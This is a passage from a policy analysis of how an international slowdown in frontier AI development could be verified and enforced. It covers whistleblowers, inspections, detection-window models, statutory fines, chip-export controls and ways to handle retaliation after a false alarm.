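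To detect smaller projects, governments would depend mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher expects these to be the most effective means of finding covert work, and both are available now. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People who report on a state project would need more than money, so he also suggests asylum for them and their families.

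Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each person on a project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 staff would have an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 staff would have an 18 percent chance. Loyalty and fear would lower both figures, since colleagues influence each other. Automation may lower them further. Scher notes that AI research needs both experts and chips today, but may need only chips once AI systems can do the research.

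Interviews and surprise inspections also have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question staff, and it lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded such an inspection. Members may have lacked good enough grounds, or they may have feared the consequences of making an accusation. The same clause in an AI agreement might also go unused.

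A limit on research would be harder to verify than a limit on training. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no way to find every group of that few chips. He thinks inspectors could still detect secret research later, because researchers who develop a better method will usually want to exploit it on a large cluster, where inspectors could notice an unpublished method.

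### Whether inspectors could start now

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, August 2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without new technology. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, propose "whole-lab inspection". Each country would send inspectors into the other's frontier labs, with physical access to the premises and read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

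Labs would have to build little to make verification possible, according to Choussat and Khoja, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for possible violations. They could also enforce rules that can't be enforced by metering power, such as a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research on their own, by starting with the jobs that use the most compute and asking what each one is for.

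Skeptics think no government will let a rival monitor its most valuable companies unless the monitoring tools protect trade secrets. In their view, a determined government could still defeat the tools that do, so an agreement would have to wait for years of research.

Like the sceptics, Baker and colleagues expect monitoring devices on and around chips to remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. But they think interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. They say it is unclear how effective these methods would be, so they are more cautious than Choussat and Khoja, who claim that inspectors could robustly verify detailed limits.

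Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would put few secrets at risk because labs have few left to protect. Staff move between labs and publish their work, spies can bribe or threaten employees, and companies can't keep out a capable state's hackers. Security is weak in these ways, but full access could still expose more. An inspector could read everything and ask the engineers to explain it, while a spy steals only some files and may not know which of them matter. If Chinese labs are about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, American labs also have more to lose from mutual openness, and their government would probably ask for something in return.

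Nuclear arms control is the main precedent for international inspections. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads, which shows that enemies can accept foreign inspectors at very sensitive sites. However, reading a lab's code may teach inspectors how to train a better model, a risk that has no equivalent in counting warheads. The precedent is therefore a good argument for letting foreign inspectors count chips in a data center, but a weaker one for letting them read everything.

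Whole-lab inspection also leaves the third question open. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare each country's declarations with production and sales records that the leading chip producers would have to hand over, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. These steps are sensible but have the same margin of error as any other count of chips.

The sceptics' case is therefore strongest against full access to code, while Choussat and Khoja's is strongest when the labs are known and the government is already frightened. A less ambitious agreement might not depend on which side is right. If it required only tests and reports, a government could admit foreign inspectors to its data centers, let its own evaluators work inside its labs, and protect whistleblowers. A rival would probably want much more than this to verify a halt to frontier training.

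### How fast inspectors must be

Finding a breach eventually is not enough if the lab has won by then. The detection window is the time between the start of a breach and the point at which it has given a decisive advantage. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around this window. Two countries, a leader and a follower, pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research, and either might secretly resume. If one does, the chance that the other catches it in time is:

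chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mw)

Here w is the detection window in months and m is the monitoring intensity, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a cheating country. The formula assumes that a finding is equally likely at any moment, so the chance of avoiding one for w months is e^(−mw).

With m = 0.25, inspectors would need four months on average to find a secret project. If the window is six months, their chance of finding it in time is 78 percent (1 − e^(−1.5)). If the window shrinks to three months, the chance drops to 53 percent. To get back to 78 percent, they would have to double m to 0.5, because the chance depends only on the product of m and w.

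Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both sides keep and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts its own program and both end up racing, which is worth 1.0 to each. A cheat that faces a detection chance of p can expect:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This equals 2.5 when p is about 32 percent, so any higher chance makes cheating unattractive. With a 12-month window, m needs to be only 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so another government that feared even a single successful breach would want far more monitoring than deterrence requires.

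Countries will also reject monitoring if it takes more from them than they gain by pausing. Gan assumes that each country loses 27 units of payoff per unit of monitoring intensity, m. A pause is worth 1.5 units more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The intensity of 0.25 in the first example would reduce each country's payoff by 6.75, so both governments would rather race.

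An agreement can work only while the monitoring intensity needed for deterrence stays below the most that both countries will accept. In Gan's model that limit stays fixed, but the required intensity rises because the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and catches up faster. The table uses Gan's figures for the window and the required intensity. Its last column shows what would happen if the countries kept monitoring at the starting level.

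| Month of the pause | Detection window (months) | Intensity needed to deter | Most that both will pay | Chance of detection at the starting intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 32 percent |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 28 percent |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 24 percent |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 20 percent |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 17 percent |

The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign if monitoring cost twice as much. If a government needed two months to restart its labs after a finding, the agreement would end eight months sooner.

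Rivals that are closer together have less time to detect cheating. In the basic version of the model, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This is because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. A follower that did all its own research and had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for.

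These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration. He says that no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control. He also assumes that every finding is true, gives the leader a fixed 12-month window, and treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as decisive. When he replaces the mild risks in these payoffs with the much higher risk of catastrophe in his scenario, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race is so dangerous that neither side believes the leader would restart. The dates are less reliable than the general result that monitoring that is adequate at the start of a pause won't stay adequate if chips accumulate.

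Gan's monitoring cost also covers only resources, not the damage a country may suffer by revealing secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider a main reason why arms control is rare. A simplified version of his model can still illustrate how whole-lab inspection might affect an agreement. If inspectors brought home enough knowledge for the follower to learn from the leader twice as fast, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8.2, and deterrence would take 46 percent more monitoring. But if full access also halved the cost of monitoring, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 months to about 3.4. The countries would then start with 4.8 months to spare instead of 5.1, so the gain and the loss would nearly cancel out. Nobody knows how much real inspections would speed up learning or reduce monitoring costs, and Choussat and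 Khoja and their opponents disagree largely about which effect is bigger.

### Common measurements and common blind spots

Uniform rules would make monitoring easier in some respects. Inspectors trained on one reporting form and one way of counting FLOP could work in any member country. Common measurements would also reduce arguments about whether a finding is real. Without them, an accused government could sincerely deny a violation, and the two sides could spend much of the detection window arguing about definitions.

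Pooling inspectors could protect secrets as well as save money. If five governments each inspected the same four labs, they would send 20 teams, and every lab would open its records to five countries. A joint inspectorate could send four teams. The United States and China would probably still insist on having their own people on each team. Scher and colleagues allow for this by having both countries verify compliance independently of the joint body.

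If everyone relies on the same method, a flaw in it could make them all miss a breach. With an intensity of 0.25 and a six-month window, as before, a 20 percent chance that the common method can't detect a particular kind of breach at all lowers the overall chance of detection from 78 to 62 percent. Hiring twice as many inspectors raises it to 76 percent, but no number of inspectors can bring it above 80 percent, because they would all use the same method.

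If governments instead split the same effort between two unrelated methods, each with its own 20 percent chance of a blind spot, the chance of detection is 67 percent with the original number of inspectors and 86 percent with twice as many. Baker and colleagues recommend combining several largely independent kinds of monitoring for this reason. A common rule can allow for this by specifying what labs must measure and report while requiring inspectors to check those reports in more than one way.

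Under MIRI's agreement, a common technical body would choose the methods for checking declared chips and update them for every country. A flaw in those methods would affect every country until the body noticed it, though the body could then correct it everywhere at once. National intelligence agencies would be a useful safeguard because they choose their own methods. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protected these independent checks by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's means of monitoring.

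## Penalties and rewards that could make compliance worthwhile

Even if inspectors catch a breach in time, a penalty smaller than the lab's gain from cheating won't deter the next one. Four laws set fines for frontier developers. The figures in the table come from the legal texts: the European Commission's *Article 101*, Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is SB 315 as enacted.

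| Law | Maximum fine | Who seeks it | Main breaches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of the preceding year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Intentional or negligent breaches, including false information and refusal to let evaluators test the model |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, failure to follow the developer's own framework |
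| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | The same as California's |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | The same, plus skipping the yearly outside audit that the law requires from 2028 |

### What the fines cost a lab

The maximum European fine is 3 percent of the preceding year's turnover, or about 11 days of that year's revenue (0.03 × 365). For a fast-growing company, this is a smaller share of current revenue. If revenue has tripled, the fine equals 3.65 days of it. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

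The American fines are far smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in every 26 minutes. Even a company with yearly revenue of $500 million, the level above which the fines apply, takes in that much in less than 18 hours. A lab would owe more for repeated violations, but 20 in California would cost it at most $20 million.

A fine can be smaller than the revenue a lab gains by breaking a rule. Suppose, using invented revenue figures, that a lab earned €20 billion last year and now earns €5 billion a month. It skips a required test and releases a model five months early, which raises its revenue over those months by 10 percent, or €2.5 billion. The largest European fine would be €600 million, so the lab would gain more than it paid even if it were certain to be caught. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, it would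 expect to pay €150 million. A certain fine would exceed the gain only if the early release added less than 2.4 percent to revenue, or less than 4.8 percent if half the extra revenue went on running the model.

Lawmakers considered heavier fines. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example takes about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $112 million, so the maximum penalties would be about $11 million and $34 million. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier text of New York's law, which Counsel Stack's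 *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces, also set higher maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

All these amounts are small compared with the gain in the example. They may still suit the current laws, because most of the American duties are to write, publish and report. A possible fine of $1 million gives a lab good reason to prepare a report that costs $100,000. The same fine would do little to deter a lab from breaking a common rule that delayed its next model by five months, so governments that copied today's penalties into a more demanding rule would encourage labs to break it.

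### Suspended training and lost customers

Suspending a lab's training takes back the time it gained by cheating. Under the 5-month rule in the earlier example, a lab that cheats gains 6.25 months, counting the value of its lead. To deter it, a suspension must last more than 25 months if the chance of being caught is one in four, or more than 12.5 months if the chance is one in two. Unlike a fine based on last year's turnover, a suspension doesn't become lighter as the lab grows.

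Governments may be reluctant to impose a 25-month halt, because it could destroy a lab and give its market to competitors, some of them foreign. A lab that its government regards as a strategic asset may reasonably expect ministers to shorten the suspension or not impose it at all. Better detection would make a breach more likely to come to light and let governments credibly threaten a shorter suspension instead. A regulator could also forbid the lab to use the model from the unlawful run, although the staff would keep what they had learned by training it.

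Illinois has a weak version of a permit to operate. From 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

Europe can threaten a lab's sales, because *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and may end the case by making the provider's promises binding. If the lab in the example earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU and had to withdraw its products there for three months, it would lose €3.75 billion, more than six times the maximum fine. The loss would be smaller if customers could switch to one of the lab's older models.

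This power has limits. The Commission could fine a provider that ignored the request, but only up to the same 3 percent cap. A withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that had built the model into their work, and they would lobby against it. The threat would not deter a lab that kept the model for internal research.

Governments could instead control access to chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. A lab that had broken the rules would then struggle to get the chips for its next training run. The threat is weaker against a lab that already owns enough chips, and strongest against one that has to expand every year to keep up.

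### Managers and whistleblowers

A company may lose from a breach while the manager who ordered it gains, for example by earning a bonus for an early launch and leaving before investigators arrive. The main fines in all four laws fall on the developer, so they do little to deter that manager. A law could require a senior executive to sign each compute report and make that person liable for a knowingly false one, as American securities law does for company accounts. This would work better against false figures than against weak safety tests, because the executive may have believed in the tests. Managers might also avoid asking questions whose answers could incriminate them, so the law would have to punish deliberate ignorance too.

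Whistleblowers raise the chance that violators are caught, which makes every other penalty more effective. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a violation or a serious danger to the public, but the term includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed an undeclared training run while maintaining the chips might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill.

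The Illinois law protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. A reward on a $1 million fine would be $300,000 at the US Securities and Exchange Commission's top rate of 30 percent. An employee with valuable shares in the lab could easily lose more than that by coming forward. The reward at the same rate would be €180 million on the €600 million fine in the European example. Legislators who want rewards to work in the American states would have to raise the fines or pay whistleblowers from another source.

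Large rewards would also attract mistaken and malicious reports. Honest labs would then face more investigations, and some of those investigations would probably end in wrongful penalties.

### Why honest members might refuse to join

The risk of wrongful penalties limits how heavy sanctions can be, because heavy sanctions could deter even labs and governments that intend to obey from joining. A lab can't opt out of its own country's law, but it can lobby against it or refuse to sign a voluntary accord. A government can stay out of a treaty.

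Let F be the loss from a sanction, p the chance that a cheat suffers it, and q the chance that an honest member suffers it by mistake. Let g be everything a member gains by cheating, V the value of membership, and C the cost of obeying. An honest member's payoff is V − C − qF. A cheat gets V − C + g − pF, and a lab or government that stays out gets nothing. Obeying is better than cheating when (p − q) × F is greater than g, and joining is better than staying out when V − C is greater than q × F. Together, these conditions set a lower and an upper bound on the sanction:

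g ÷ (p − q) < F < (V − C) ÷ q

For the 5-month rule used earlier, C is 5 and g is 6.25. Suppose membership is worth 8 months to a lab, because it brings chips, customers and the restraint of rivals. The table shows how the bounds move when only the two probabilities change.

| Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest member | Sanction must exceed | Sanction must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
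| 25 percent | 2 percent | 27 months | 150 months |
| 25 percent | 10 percent | 42 months | 30 months |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 16 months | 30 months |

In the middle row, no penalty works. A penalty of 35 months would be too light to stop cheating but too heavy for honest members to risk. With a 25 percent chance of catching cheats, the smallest penalty that deters cheating equals the largest that honest members would risk when inspectors wrongly punish about 8 percent of them. Governments could solve this problem by improving detection, as the last row shows, or by requiring a shorter delay. Halving the delay to 2.5 months would make any penalty between 21 and 55 months workable, provided membership was still worth 8.

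These inputs are invented, and the model treats joining as a single decision based on average outcomes. A lab that would go bankrupt under a 30-month suspension might stay out even if the risk of a mistake were tiny.

Fair procedure can lower the risk of a wrongful penalty. Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Illinois exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. But hearings and appeals take months, and a cheating lab can use that time to extend its lead.

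The value of membership also depends on who else has joined. Suppose it would be worth 10 months if the rules covered all the world's frontier training capacity, and proportionally less at lower coverage. With a sanction of 30 months and a 2 percent risk of wrongful punishment, an honest member expects to lose 5 + 0.6, or 5.6 months, so joining is worthwhile only once coverage passes 56 percent. Below that level, everyone might wait for others to join first, so founding members would need some benefit that doesn't depend on coverage, such as early access to chips.

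The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 as it moved through the Illinois legislature, which is a little evidence about which laws labs will accept. The state's fines were evidently not large enough to make them oppose the bill. Their support doesn't show whether they would have backed a law that could halt their training for two years.

### Certifying countries and withholding chips

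An international body could vote to fine the United States or China but would have no way to collect the money. Proposals for disciplining governments therefore rely mostly on withholding something those governments want.

Under certification of jurisdictions, an international agency would assess each country's regulatory system instead of inspecting every lab itself. It would check whether the national law met the common standard and whether the regulator enforced it. Belfield proposes giving this work to an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips. A government that went easy on a favoured lab would put the chip supply of all its companies at risk.

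Belfield points out that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each good that nuclear exporters restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. His argument assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more computing power. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the argument.

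If the agency withdrew a country's certificate over a single lab's breach, however, the country's universities and hospitals would also lose access to new chips. The agency might therefore hesitate, and governments would learto count on that. A graded penalty, such as a 10 percent cut in the country's chip imports, would be easier to impose.

The threat to withhold chips is credible against most countries because the United States already restricts chip exports for strategic reasons. It is not credible against the United States itself, because Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control the most important steps in production, would have to refuse to supply an ally they rely on for security. American labs might take a European market ban more seriously, but the EU would have to expect trade retaliation.

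Threatening to withhold chips can't deter China from a new breach, because Washington already denies it the best ones and, since November, much of the remote access to them. The United States could instead offer to lift some of the restrictions in return for verified compliance and threaten to restore them after a breach. China would have to believe that the offer would outlast the administration that made it. It has reason to doubt that, because one administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule and the next abandoned it within months. Chinese leaders might also prefer to develop their own chip industry, so that nobody could use the threat against them again.

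Special hardware could apply such a penalty without customs checks by requiring chips to hold a licence that expires unless renewed. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed this mechanism, it might deliberately include a flaw and exploit it to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. The United States and China would therefore each fear that the other could switch off its data centers during an unrelated dispute.

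### Sharing technology with the country that is behind

A leading country could share some of its discoveries with a rival instead of threatening it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which the country behind agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical knowledge in return. The paper compares this deal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear energy.

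Money wouldn't work as well, because the leader would eventually have no reason to keep paying. Suppose the follower country can mount a serious challenge only while it is less than 12 months behind. It starts 6 months behind and stops competing in return for regular payments. The leader continues its research, so after another 6 months the follower is too far behind to mount a serious challenge and the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this and refuses the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the follower could take the money and keep racing. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the follower stays 6 months behind and can resume the race whenever the sharing stops.

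Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for winning is high, in some cases the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between the leader and the follower is neither too large nor too small. A distant follower can't force the leader to make a deal. If the two are nearly level, the follower has a good chance of winning and little reason to give up.

In their model, the bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring. They also argue that a leader would struggle to hide discoveries it was turning into commercial products. But a leader could still hide its most important research by keeping it out of its products.

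No outside body would have to impose this arrangement on the United States or China. Each side's threat would be credible because it would only have to withdraw its own cooperation. If Scher and colleagues are right that Chinese labs are about six months behind, the United States would do the sharing. The main obstacle is getting Washington to begin, because a government that restricts even chip rentals to Chinese companies is unlikely to hand over its labs' discoveries. It would also worry that knowledge useful for a harmless product could help build a dangerous model, a concern that critics of civilian nuclear aid also had.

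Unlike a uniform rule, the arrangement restrains only the country that is behind. The leader continues developing the dangerous technology, with less pressure to hurry. Nuclear weapons states kept their weapons on similar terms. Stafford and Trager consider the treaty a success because only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could have built nuclear weapons have done so, though they acknowledge that alliances also contributed. China already has powerful AI companies and official ambitions to lead the field, so it would probably find permanent second place much harder to accept than Egypt or Ukraine found giving up nuclear weapons.

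### Suspending the agreement in response to a breach

The easiest penalty for the United States and China to impose on each other would be to stop complying. If one exceeded a shared limit, the other could temporarily lift the limit on its own labs. Neither would need a court or a third country's permission, and fear of falling behind would push both to retaliate this way.

Downs and colleagues explain that such a suspension must harm the violator at least as much as the violation could have benefited it, but doesn't have to match the breach. They quote Mitchell's objection that in a treaty with many members, suspension also harms those that have complied. A pact between two countries largely avoids that problem for its members, though suspending it would expose everyone else to a renewed race.

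As in Gan's model, the threat to resume training isn't credible if a race would be too dangerous for the country making the threat. It also isn't credible if that country's labs can't restart. A government could keep chips installed and teams together so that training could resume within weeks, but those preparations would also help that government cheat.

Governments also need a lawful way to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A government that would otherwise secretly break an AI agreement might use such a clause instead, which would at least warn the others. If a training run took six months to give a decisive advantage, three months' notice would give rivals nine months to respond, as long as the departing country followed the rules until its notice expired.

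### Retaliating against a false alarm

Retaliation is most dangerous when it responds to a breach that never happened. Suppose that each month the United States and China each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. Over three years, that makes 72 chances for a false alarm, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^72, or about 52 percent. If any false alarm ended the agreement, the agreement would be more likely than not to collapse within three years even if both sides obeyed it.

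A limited response can have the same result. If the United States suspended its limits for one month because of a false alarm, China, which had broken no rule, would see a real breach and might suspend its own limits the next month. Chayes and Chayes, quoted by Downs and colleagues, warn of "a long echo of alternating retaliations". The exchange would die out if each side made its response half as large as the last, but a response that takes away only half of what the violator gained won't deter deliberate cheating.

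Governments could respond to suspicion in steps, asking for an explanation and then an inspection before suspending anything. If inspections cleared up nine out of ten false alarms, the chance of a wrongful suspension over three years would fall from 52 to 7 percent. The agreement could also set in advance how long a suspension may last and bar the other side from responding with its own. The World Trade Organization handles retaliation roughly this way, though neither the United States nor China is likely to let an outside panel decide when it may restart its labs. They could at least request explanations through the channel for AI incidents that they announced in September.

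Labs could also respond to a breach in steps, as in the LessWrong plan for waits between releases, where a breach would be public at once. When training is secret, each step uses up time. In the earlier example, inspectors had a 78 percent chance of finding a breach within six months. If governments then spent two months on questions and a site visit, inspectors would have to find the breach within four months, and their chance would drop to 63 percent. Restoring it would take 50 percent more monitoring. A less burdensome remedy would be for the accused country to switch off the suspected chips while inspectors visited. An honest country would lose two months' use of one site, and a cheating one would gain nothing from the delay unless it had a second, undiscovered site.
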